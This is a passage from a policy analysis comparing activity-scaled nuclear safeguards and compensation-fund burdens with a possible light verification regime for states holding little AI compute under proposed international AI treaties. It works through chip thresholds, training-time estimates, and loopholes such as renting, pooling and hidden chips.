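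Voluntary payments weaken the argument that effort follows risk, because some of it may follow donors' interests instead. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column published by the Asia-Pacific policy network APLN, warns that such payments could give donors disproportionate influence. Many developing countries also worry that safeguards will take money from technical assistance. In its 2024 safeguards resolution, the IAEA's General Conference stressed that strengthening safeguards should not reduce the resources for such assistance.

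### A compensation fund that exempts states without reactors

In January 2026 the parties to another nuclear treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, decided to tie payment more closely to activity. The convention, in force since 2015, sets up a fund for the victims of a nuclear accident. The country with the damaged installation must first make available at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). The other parties contribute only if an accident causes damage above that amount.

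Under the original formula, states with nuclear power contribute more than 90% of the fund, in proportion to their installed capacity, according to an IAEA factsheet. The parties share the rest according to their UN rates. A state without reactors therefore pays something, unless it is on the lowest UN rate.

The parties discussed removing this duty at a meeting in Vienna in June 2025. The IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) describes the removal as a step to encourage more countries to join. The parties adopted the change by consensus on 13 January 2026. The *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, frees every state with no nuclear reactors from contributing. Its preamble gives the aim as "a more equitable allocation of financial burden".

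Of the 12 parties, only Benin and Montenegro have no reactor capacity, and the fund would lose just SDR 3,756, or about £4,000, without their contributions, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), written for the British parliament. Benin, which stood to gain, was the only party that did not attend the conference.

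Ghana has given the clearest approval of any developing country. Its embassy in Austria called the new allocation "fairer and more proportionate" in *Ghana signs amendment to the convention on supplementary compensation for nuclear damage*. The embassy blamed low African participation on concern about financial obligations, particularly for states without reactors. Ghana has reactor capacity by the British ministry's count, so it would not get the exemption it praised, though it does have an interest in more African states joining.

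Benin and Montenegro would have paid very little, so it is unclear why the cost should have deterred anyone. Larger economies without reactors would owe more, and finance ministries may dislike an obligation whose timing they can't predict. Governments may also object in principle to paying for damage from other countries' reactors, even if the bill is small.

The amendment has not yet been properly tested, because every party must ratify it before it takes effect. The European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026) records a July 2026 proposal to authorise Lithuania and Poland to join the convention and its amendment. The amendment may not be the reason for the proposal, since Lithuania had signed the convention before the change and Poland had attended the June 2025 meeting as an observer.

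The exemption is easier to defend than the original SQP. Excusing Montenegro from a payment takes almost nothing from the fund and doesn't reduce what others know about Montenegro. The original SQP excused states from their initial report, and without that report the IAEA can't check whether a state should be exempt.

### Fixed costs in small administrations

Some safeguards work does not shrink with the amount of material. Suppose a government needs 60 working days to appoint an official, write the regulations and survey the country, and then a tenth of a day to list each item it finds. A state with six items would need 60.6 days, or about ten days per item. A state with ten thousand items would need 1,060 days, or about a tenth of a day per item. The state with six items would do less work in total but nearly a hundred times as much per item.

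The revised SQP does little to reduce the burden of surveying nuclear material, because the initial report still requires a survey. Suspending that report again would bring back the weakness of the 1974 version.

It would be better for others to help with the fixed costs. In its *Statement delivered by the Delegation of the Republic of Azerbaijan* (2020), the Non-Aligned Movement's Vienna chapter noted that many states lacked effective systems for nuclear accounting. It asked the IAEA for more help rather than exemptions. Neighbours could also share a regional authority, much as Euratom's members do, so that one trained team served several countries. Each government would still need its own laws and a minister willing to approve the arrangements.

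### Large civil programmes and everyone's security

A country with many reactors admits inspectors partly to reassure other countries. Its operators prepare records and sometimes stop work so that inspectors can measure material, while a country without reactors gets the same assurance with almost no effort. On this view, states with large programmes provide an unpaid public service.

States with reactors get something in return for accepting more inspection. Verified peaceful use makes it easier for them to buy fuel and technology, their neighbours accept inspection too, and their reactors supply electricity. These states have also created much of the risk that the inspectors come to check. The IAEA pays its inspectors from a budget that members fund mainly according to income, so a rich country without reactors helps to pay for inspections in a poorer country that has them.

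This answers the complaint about the IAEA's costs better than the complaint about time lost at a plant, which the IAEA normally doesn't pay for. When states with large programmes complained of over-inspection in the 1990s, they objected more to the amount of inspection than to the idea that states with nuclear activity should be inspected.

Better figures would make this argument easier to settle. In 2020 the Non-Aligned Movement praised the IAEA for breaking down the cost of safeguards by state and asked it to continue. A government can use such figures to see whether a large programme is expensive to safeguard in total, per kilogram or both, but not to decide which measure is fair.

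### Relief that becomes an entitlement

A state with lighter terms may keep them because it comes to see them as its right, or because it never acts to give them up. Eleven states still had the original SQP twenty years after the Board judged it a weakness.

Shielding ended differently. The General Conference agreed on the phase-out periods in advance, and each category's payments rose every year until the relief ended. No member had to exchange letters to accept its own increase. The process was slow, but governments could foresee each increase.

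The best reply to the objection is therefore to decide how relief will end before granting it. An SQP already does this for states that become more active, since it lapses when they cross a threshold. But it has no way to update the terms for states that stay small. An automatic review date could provide one, although governments might resist it more strongly than a timetable for payments, because a review could lead to inspections.

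### The five nuclear-weapon states

Under the NPT, safeguards burdens grow with nuclear activity only among the non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states may choose which civil plants, if any, they open to the IAEA, even though they would carry some of the heaviest burdens if the same principle applied to them.

One defence of this arrangement is that safeguards verify a promise not to make nuclear weapons, and the five did not make that promise. Confirming that a British power reactor had lost no plutonium would show little, because Britain is allowed to keep plutonium for weapons anyway. Fully inspecting all five would also take a lot of money from work elsewhere. NPT parties recognised the cost in 2010, when they called for wider safeguards on civil plants in these states "in the most economic and practical way possible".

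The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT has a good answer to part of this. The five promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to others, and the group argues that full safeguards would help verify that they keep this promise. Safeguards would also provide a baseline for checking disarmament later. The defence therefore explains why inspection in these states has a different purpose, but not why it should be voluntary.

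Scaling safeguards duties among the other states need not be unfair just because the five nuclear-weapon states have lighter duties. Making Tuvalu file as many reports as Japan would not narrow the gap between Japan and the United States. But a government that resents that gap has a reason to reject any new duty, however light, until the five accept more duties themselves.

### Evidence that governments think scaling is fair

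By June 2025, 86 states had the revised SQP. This is stronger evidence of acceptance than signatures on the original, because many of the 86 gave up lighter terms to adopt the revision. But they did so after years of letters and seminars, and none of them had to say how much inspection there should be in states with large nuclear programmes, such as Japan. A government that finds the whole system unfair could still accept a protocol that requires a few weeks' work.

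The General Conference has endorsed the principle more directly. In the 2024 resolution, the IAEA's members welcomed keeping the SQP as part of safeguards and noted the IAEA's intention to concentrate on the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle. They also called for non-discriminatory treatment, so they evidently did not see either practice as discriminatory. However, the text gives no vote count, and a state can support a long resolution while disliking some of its paragraphs.

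In their two papers, the non-aligned states complain about the privileges of the nuclear-weapon states and about pressure to turn voluntary measures into legal duties. They do not object in either paper to more inspection for larger programmes. This is only weak evidence that they consider such inspection fair, because a joint statement leaves out whatever the group's members can't agree on, and the movement includes Iran, with its enrichment programme, as well as many countries with no reactor.

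Votes are also better evidence of which states countries think should be under safeguards than of how much inspection they think each state should get. In 2025, 120 countries supported an Egyptian resolution calling for full safeguards on all nuclear activities in the Middle East, according to Egypt's foreign ministry (Gulf Times, *IAEA adopts resolution on safeguards for all nuclear facilities in Middle East*). They wanted the same coverage for every state in the region. Similarly, when Saudi Arabia demanded parity in 2005, it compared itself with other SQP states, not with Japan.

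There is little public evidence that states approve of burdens that grow with activity. Ghana praised a rule about payments, not safeguards, and the large nuclear states that joined the consensus on that rule gave up only a few thousand pounds. Confidential interviews with safeguards officials would be more useful, because an official could admit that their government signed only because signing was easy, or that it objected but saw no point in arguing.

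### When states have accepted scaling

The record shows more clearly under what conditions governments accept burdens that scale with activity than whether they approve of them. Some of these conditions appear in several cases and others in only one.

| Condition | Evidence | How widely it appears |
|---|---|---|
| All states in the group accept the same basic duty | Non-nuclear-weapon states all accept safeguards; parties that pay nothing into the compensation fund still follow its liability rules | Two treaties |
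| Objective facts decide the treatment | Material limits for the SQP, the presence of reactors for the fund, and the closed list of factors for State-level plans | Several cases |
| States with large programmes get limits on their burden | The inspection ceilings of 1971 | Single case |
| A tighter rule applies to every state with the same relief | The SQP revision of 2005 | Single case |
| Relief ends on a timetable agreed in advance | The end of shielding | Single case |
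| States without the activity pay nothing | The 2026 compensation amendment | Single case, not yet in force |

Of the individual cases, the ceilings provide the strongest evidence. West Germany and Japan wanted them before they would ratify the NPT, and both ratified it afterwards. The 2005 revision is weaker evidence, because most states took years to accept it even though it didn't single anyone out. The shielding timetable worked as planned, but governments only had to pay money, not admit inspectors or disclose what was in their laboratories.

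## 2023 to 2026: could states with little AI compute have a similar light regime?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI systems and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. None is in force. Several use nuclear safeguards as a model and face a similar problem, because most states have little compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Monitoring all of these states closely would take many inspectors, who would probably find very little.

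The proposals measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, and a chip by its speed in FLOP per second. Chips are usually compared with the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. Other chips count as more or less than one "H100-equivalent" depending on their speed.

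### Where the compute is

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) catalogued about 500 large systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance, China had 15%, and all other countries together had the remaining 10%. The catalogue covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

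These figures provide little information about small holders, because the catalogue excludes any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. A new system with fewer than about 2,000 H100s would have been too small to include.

A census of cloud services by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu gives a better idea of which countries have any AI chips. It covers nine large providers from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The other nine had chips only for running finished models. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one.

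These companies' public clouds therefore have no AI chips in about 160 of the UN's 193 member states. Those states may still have some in universities, ministries or local cloud companies, which the census did not count.

The number of states that would qualify depends heavily on the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so one well-funded university could own more than that. At the same price, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. Fewer than 100 states would be below a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents only if more than 60 of the 160 had at least that much hardware outside the nine companies' clouds. That seems unlikely, so a reasonable guess is that between 100 and 160 states would be below this limit.

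The research institute Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). If 160 states had 1,000 each, together they would have less than 1% of that total.

### What the proposals ask of small holders

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four of them, including Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), concentrate on verification methods and set no thresholds. The other four all date from 2025:

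- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit;
- *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues;
- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre.

The table's last column converts limits in FLOP per second into numbers of H100s, assuming the limits refer to a chip's top speed at 16-bit precision.

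| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors training runs above | Licenses or monitors chips above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s |

The thresholds for the training bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Nuclear limits are based on how much material a bomb needs, but AI has no comparable quantity. Scher and colleagues write that they chose a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

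Their draft is also the most demanding for small holders. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each cluster of chips, meaning chips that are in one place or networked to work together. It does not apply to the state's total. A state with even one cluster above the limit would have to:

- put the cluster in a declared facility within 120 days, and register the type, number and location of its chips;
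- update the register at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval;
- accept continuous on-site checks of what the chips are doing; and
- have American and Chinese inspectors approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing, at the site, before it starts.

Suppose a state's only cluster is at a university, with three servers of eight H100s each. The draft uses this size as an example of a cluster its rules would cover. The 24 chips would cost about $750,000. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need 12 days to reach 10²² FLOP and more than three years to reach 10²⁴. The state would still have to submit at least four register updates a year and accept continuous monitoring. Even under full nuclear safeguards, a laboratory with a few grams of plutonium faces much lighter requirements.

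The draft offers some relief by letting inspectors use different methods at different clusters, depending partly on how likely each one is to do AI work. The owners of a small cluster could also move their chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely, but a state whose only cluster is the university's has no larger data centre to move them to.

A state with no covered cluster would have much less to do, but it would still need an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers, penalises banned research and handles accidental discoveries. If the agreement's governing council suspected a site, the state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

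The draft's articles on chips contain no separate terms for states with few chips. Its commentary on the 16-chip rule cites IAEA inspections and naval, missile and chemical weapons treaties as precedents, but not the small quantities protocol (SQP). Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in all eight proposals into categories, which do not include a lighter regime for small states.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closer to the idea. He points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends building a limited system for AI first. But he says this first system should have the legal authority to close its gaps quickly, which the original SQP lacked. On Baker's reasoning, a light regime for compute could start with very few inspections, as long as the inspectors kept the right to do more.

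### An illustrative protocol

The revised SQP can be adapted to compute fairly directly. The illustrative version below, which is not an existing proposal, assumes an agreement that bans or licenses training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It begins with a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents for the whole state.

| Part | Revised SQP | Illustrative protocol for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Nuclear material below set amounts, and no existing or planned facility | At most 1,000 H100-equivalents in the country, whoever owns them |
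| Initial declaration | A list of nuclear material that the IAEA can verify | A list of every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents, with its owner, plus an estimate of all other AI chips |
| Yearly report | Imports and exports | Chips that came in, left, changed owner or went out of use |
| Early notice | When the state decides to build a facility | When anyone decides to build a data centre, or orders chips, that would take the state over the limit |
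| Inspection | Ad hoc and special inspections, but no routine ones | Visits to check the declaration or follow up a question, but no continuous monitoring |
| Lapse | When the state exceeds a limit or decides to build a facility | When the state exceeds the limit or makes such a decision |

Suppose the university with 24 H100s is in a state where a telephone company has another 96. The state declares two sites and 120 chips, then reports once a year. If the government later approves a data centre with 2,000 chips, the protocol lapses on the day of the decision, so the full rules apply before construction starts.

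The early notice has to cover chip orders because a state can add chips without building anything. A reactor takes years to build, and people notice the construction. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, so ten containers parked in a car park could bring a state to the limit.

To check whether 1,000 chips is a sensible limit, we can calculate how long a training run would take on them. The time is the run's size in FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. If the run achieves 40% of top speed, 1,000 H100s perform 1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them about 25 million seconds, or 290 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

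| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 300 | 23 hours | 10 days | 98 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A limit of 1,000 chips is therefore too high for this agreement, because the state reports once a year and its chips could complete a forbidden run between two reports. Scher and colleagues also use faster assumptions, in which chips work at 8-bit precision, doubling their top speed, and achieve 50% of that speed. Every run is then two and a half times as fast, so 1,000 chips would need about 117 days.

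With a limit of 300 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take slightly more than a year even under the faster assumptions. An inspector visiting at any time that year might find it in progress. Three hundred H100s would cost about $9 million, so somewhat fewer states would qualify than with a limit of 1,000, but probably still most of the 160 without a large public cloud.

If the agreement banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft does, the chip limit would have to be ten times lower. On the faster assumptions, only a state with about 30 chips or fewer would need more than a year to complete a banned run. The university's cluster would fit under that limit, but the telephone company's would not. A ban this strict would leave very little room for a light regime, while a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would leave a lot.

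### What inspectors could and could not find

A light regime would save inspectors' time, which is likely to be scarce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as ready to use today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet. People on site would therefore do much of the checking in the near term.

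There could be many sites to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need. Most may have few AI chips or none, but if only one in ten had a covered cluster, there would be 1,000 to 3,000 sites to monitor, compared with a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities under the NPT. Baker is more optimistic about cost. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres that do compute-intensive AI development would cost about the same as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. His estimate is for large-scale development, so it supports concentrating on the big sites.

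Chips are also easier to track than nuclear material in one respect, because nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked new chips from the factory, they could compare a small state's yearly report with records of what suppliers had shipped there.

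Supplier records would help less with chips that were already in use when the agreement started. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, but about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. That is about 17 times the combined allowance of all UN member states, at 300 chips each.

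Satellites would not find small numbers of hidden chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 may look like any air-conditioned container. In one test of automatic detection from satellite images, the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

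An inspector could therefore confirm that the university has 24 chips and the telephone company 96, but could not show that the state has no others. The IAEA has the same difficulty with undeclared nuclear material. The protocol allows 300 chips, but satellite images would probably reveal hidden chips only once there were around 10,000. A state that hid 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

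This is a weakness of verifying compute in general, and the full rules would not remove it. A government willing to hide 5,000 chips would leave them out of a quarterly register as readily as a yearly one. Full rules would help mainly when a company hid chips from its own government, because officials who have to keep a register up to date are more likely to ask for sales records. MIRI's draft also relies on whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies, and a light protocol could keep both with little burden on the state.

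Better monitoring technology might also reduce the burden on small holders. Scher and colleagues expect that chips with secure built-in monitoring could be ready after two to five years of development, and that inspectors could then check chips remotely with confidence. A university could have such chips without on-site inspections. Special terms for small holders would then matter less, so the first version of a light protocol might need to last only until this monitoring is available.

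### Renting chips

Nuclear material has to be present where someone uses it, but a customer can rent chips on another continent over the internet. Pilz and colleagues caution that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily show who uses it.

The number of chips in a state may not show who runs them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. If one of these companies built a data centre with 2,000 chips in a small state and rented them to foreign customers, the state would lose its light terms even if its own people used almost none of the chips.

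An exemption would give a company no advantage if it rented chips in a country under the full rules, because inspectors there already check what the chips do, whoever the customer is. A company in an exempt state could rent 10,000 H100s this way and complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, while its own government truthfully declared 120 chips, but the run would break the training limit at a site under inspection.

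Renting undermines the light regime when the chips are in an exempt state, because nobody monitors them continuously. A foreign developer could deliberately look for such places. Counting by territory can't reveal this, but the yearly report could also name each site's main users. The proposals by Al Ramiah and Miotti and their colleagues already include "know your customer" checks, which require companies that rent out compute to establish who their customers are. Governments could require these checks in exempt states too, where they would take little work because there are few chips to rent.

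### Pooling exempt chips

To pool nuclear material from several exempt states, someone has to ship it to one place, but chips in different states can work together over a network. Suppose a company puts 290 H100s in each of 50 exempt states. Every state stays below its limit of 300, but the company has 14,500 chips in total. If the chips worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days.

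They would not work that well, because the links between countries are much slower than those inside a data centre. How much this would slow a training run depends on the training method, and the methods are improving. Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly spread training over several locations, because a single site may not get enough electricity.

The inspectorate could respond by counting chips by owner as well as by state. The yearly reports would name the owner of each site, so the inspectorate could see that one company had 14,500 chips in places with light terms and apply the full rules to all of them. The company could hide its ownership by using 50 subsidiaries or local partners, but it would still need to buy the chips, and supplier records might connect the purchases.

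MIRI's draft also addresses this by defining a cluster to include chips that are far apart if they are networked to perform workloads together. This closes the loophole legally, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, which takes closer monitoring than a light protocol provides. The draft also restricts research on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

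The agreement could also cap the total for all exempt states. If the cap were 10,000 H100-equivalents, a hundred states could have 100 each, or fewer states could have more. A total cap would limit the danger from pooling better than any rule for individual states. But a state could lose its light terms because other exempt states had bought chips, which governments would probably consider unfair.

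### A limit that has to fall

The SQP's limits could stay as they were in 1974 because a bomb still takes about as much plutonium as it did then. A limit on chips would go out of date much sooner. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve. To prevent the same capabilities, the training threshold and the limit for small holders would both have to fall at that rate.

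The rate is uncertain, and progress is uneven. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' worth of progress. The table therefore shows what a limit of 300 H100-equivalents would become at three assumed rates.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
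|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 300 | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| Factor of 3 | 300 | 100 | 33 | 11 |
| Factor of 5 | 300 | 60 | 12 | 2 |

If the limit fell at the middle rate, the university's 24 chips would exceed it within three years, even if the university bought no more. States would exceed it sooner if they replaced old chips with better ones. In the leading supercomputers, performance per chip has risen by a factor of 1.6 a year. A state that began with 30 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the limit, and whose compute grew at that rate would exceed the falling limit after about a year and a half.

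Revising the limit state by state, as the IAEA revised the SQP, would be too slow. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. An AI agreement would need a limit that falls on a fixed schedule, or one that a technical body can change without asking each state.

MIRI's draft takes the second approach. The head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change would last 30 days unless the governing council extended it. The draft also tries to slow the fall by banning research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked, a limit for small holders could last much longer. But a few researchers with ordinary computers can do some of this work, so the ban has to apply even in states with no AI chips. A light protocol that suspended duties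 about chips would therefore have to keep those about research to be safe.

A state with a small cluster can also build on models that others have trained. Developers have released many large models for anyone to download, and training such a model further takes much less computation than creating it. MIRI's draft bans further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. A state with 300 H100s would reach that limit in about ten days, compared with 2.7 years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement that covered modified models would therefore need a much lower limit for small holders than one that covered only new models.

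A small cluster can run a finished model even if it does no training. In 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were capable enough for this to matter much, but they warned that an agreement would also need controls on running models if more dangerous ones were developed before it was in place. The case for exempting small holders would then be much weaker, since even 24 chips might be enough to run a dangerous model.

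### Who would set the terms

MIRI's draft would give a small state some things that the NPT does not. The same training ban would apply to every party, including the United States and China. Governing council members would fund the regular budget, so a small state outside the council would pay nothing toward it. It could also buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while suppliers would normally have to refuse to sell to states outside the agreement.

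A state with little AI compute would have little say in the rules, however. The council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, which would each have a veto and could add other members. Other states could only recommend amendments, and an amendment would take effect for everyone once the council agreed. This avoids the problem of states that never answer a letter asking them to accept a change, because their individual agreement wouldn't be needed.

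Inspections would also be unequal. The council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own suspected sites, while a small state could not. A government that insists on equal treatment, as Saudi Arabia did in 2005, could object to this even if it had no chips to inspect.

A fixed schedule for the limit could partly answer this objection. The parties could agree on it before they joined, much as IAEA members agreed in advance on when their discounts on safeguards payments would end. A government could then work out when its university's cluster would come under the full rules and ask for help preparing for them. But the schedule would have to be based on a forecast of technical progress, and if progress turned out faster, the council would still need some power to lower the limit early.
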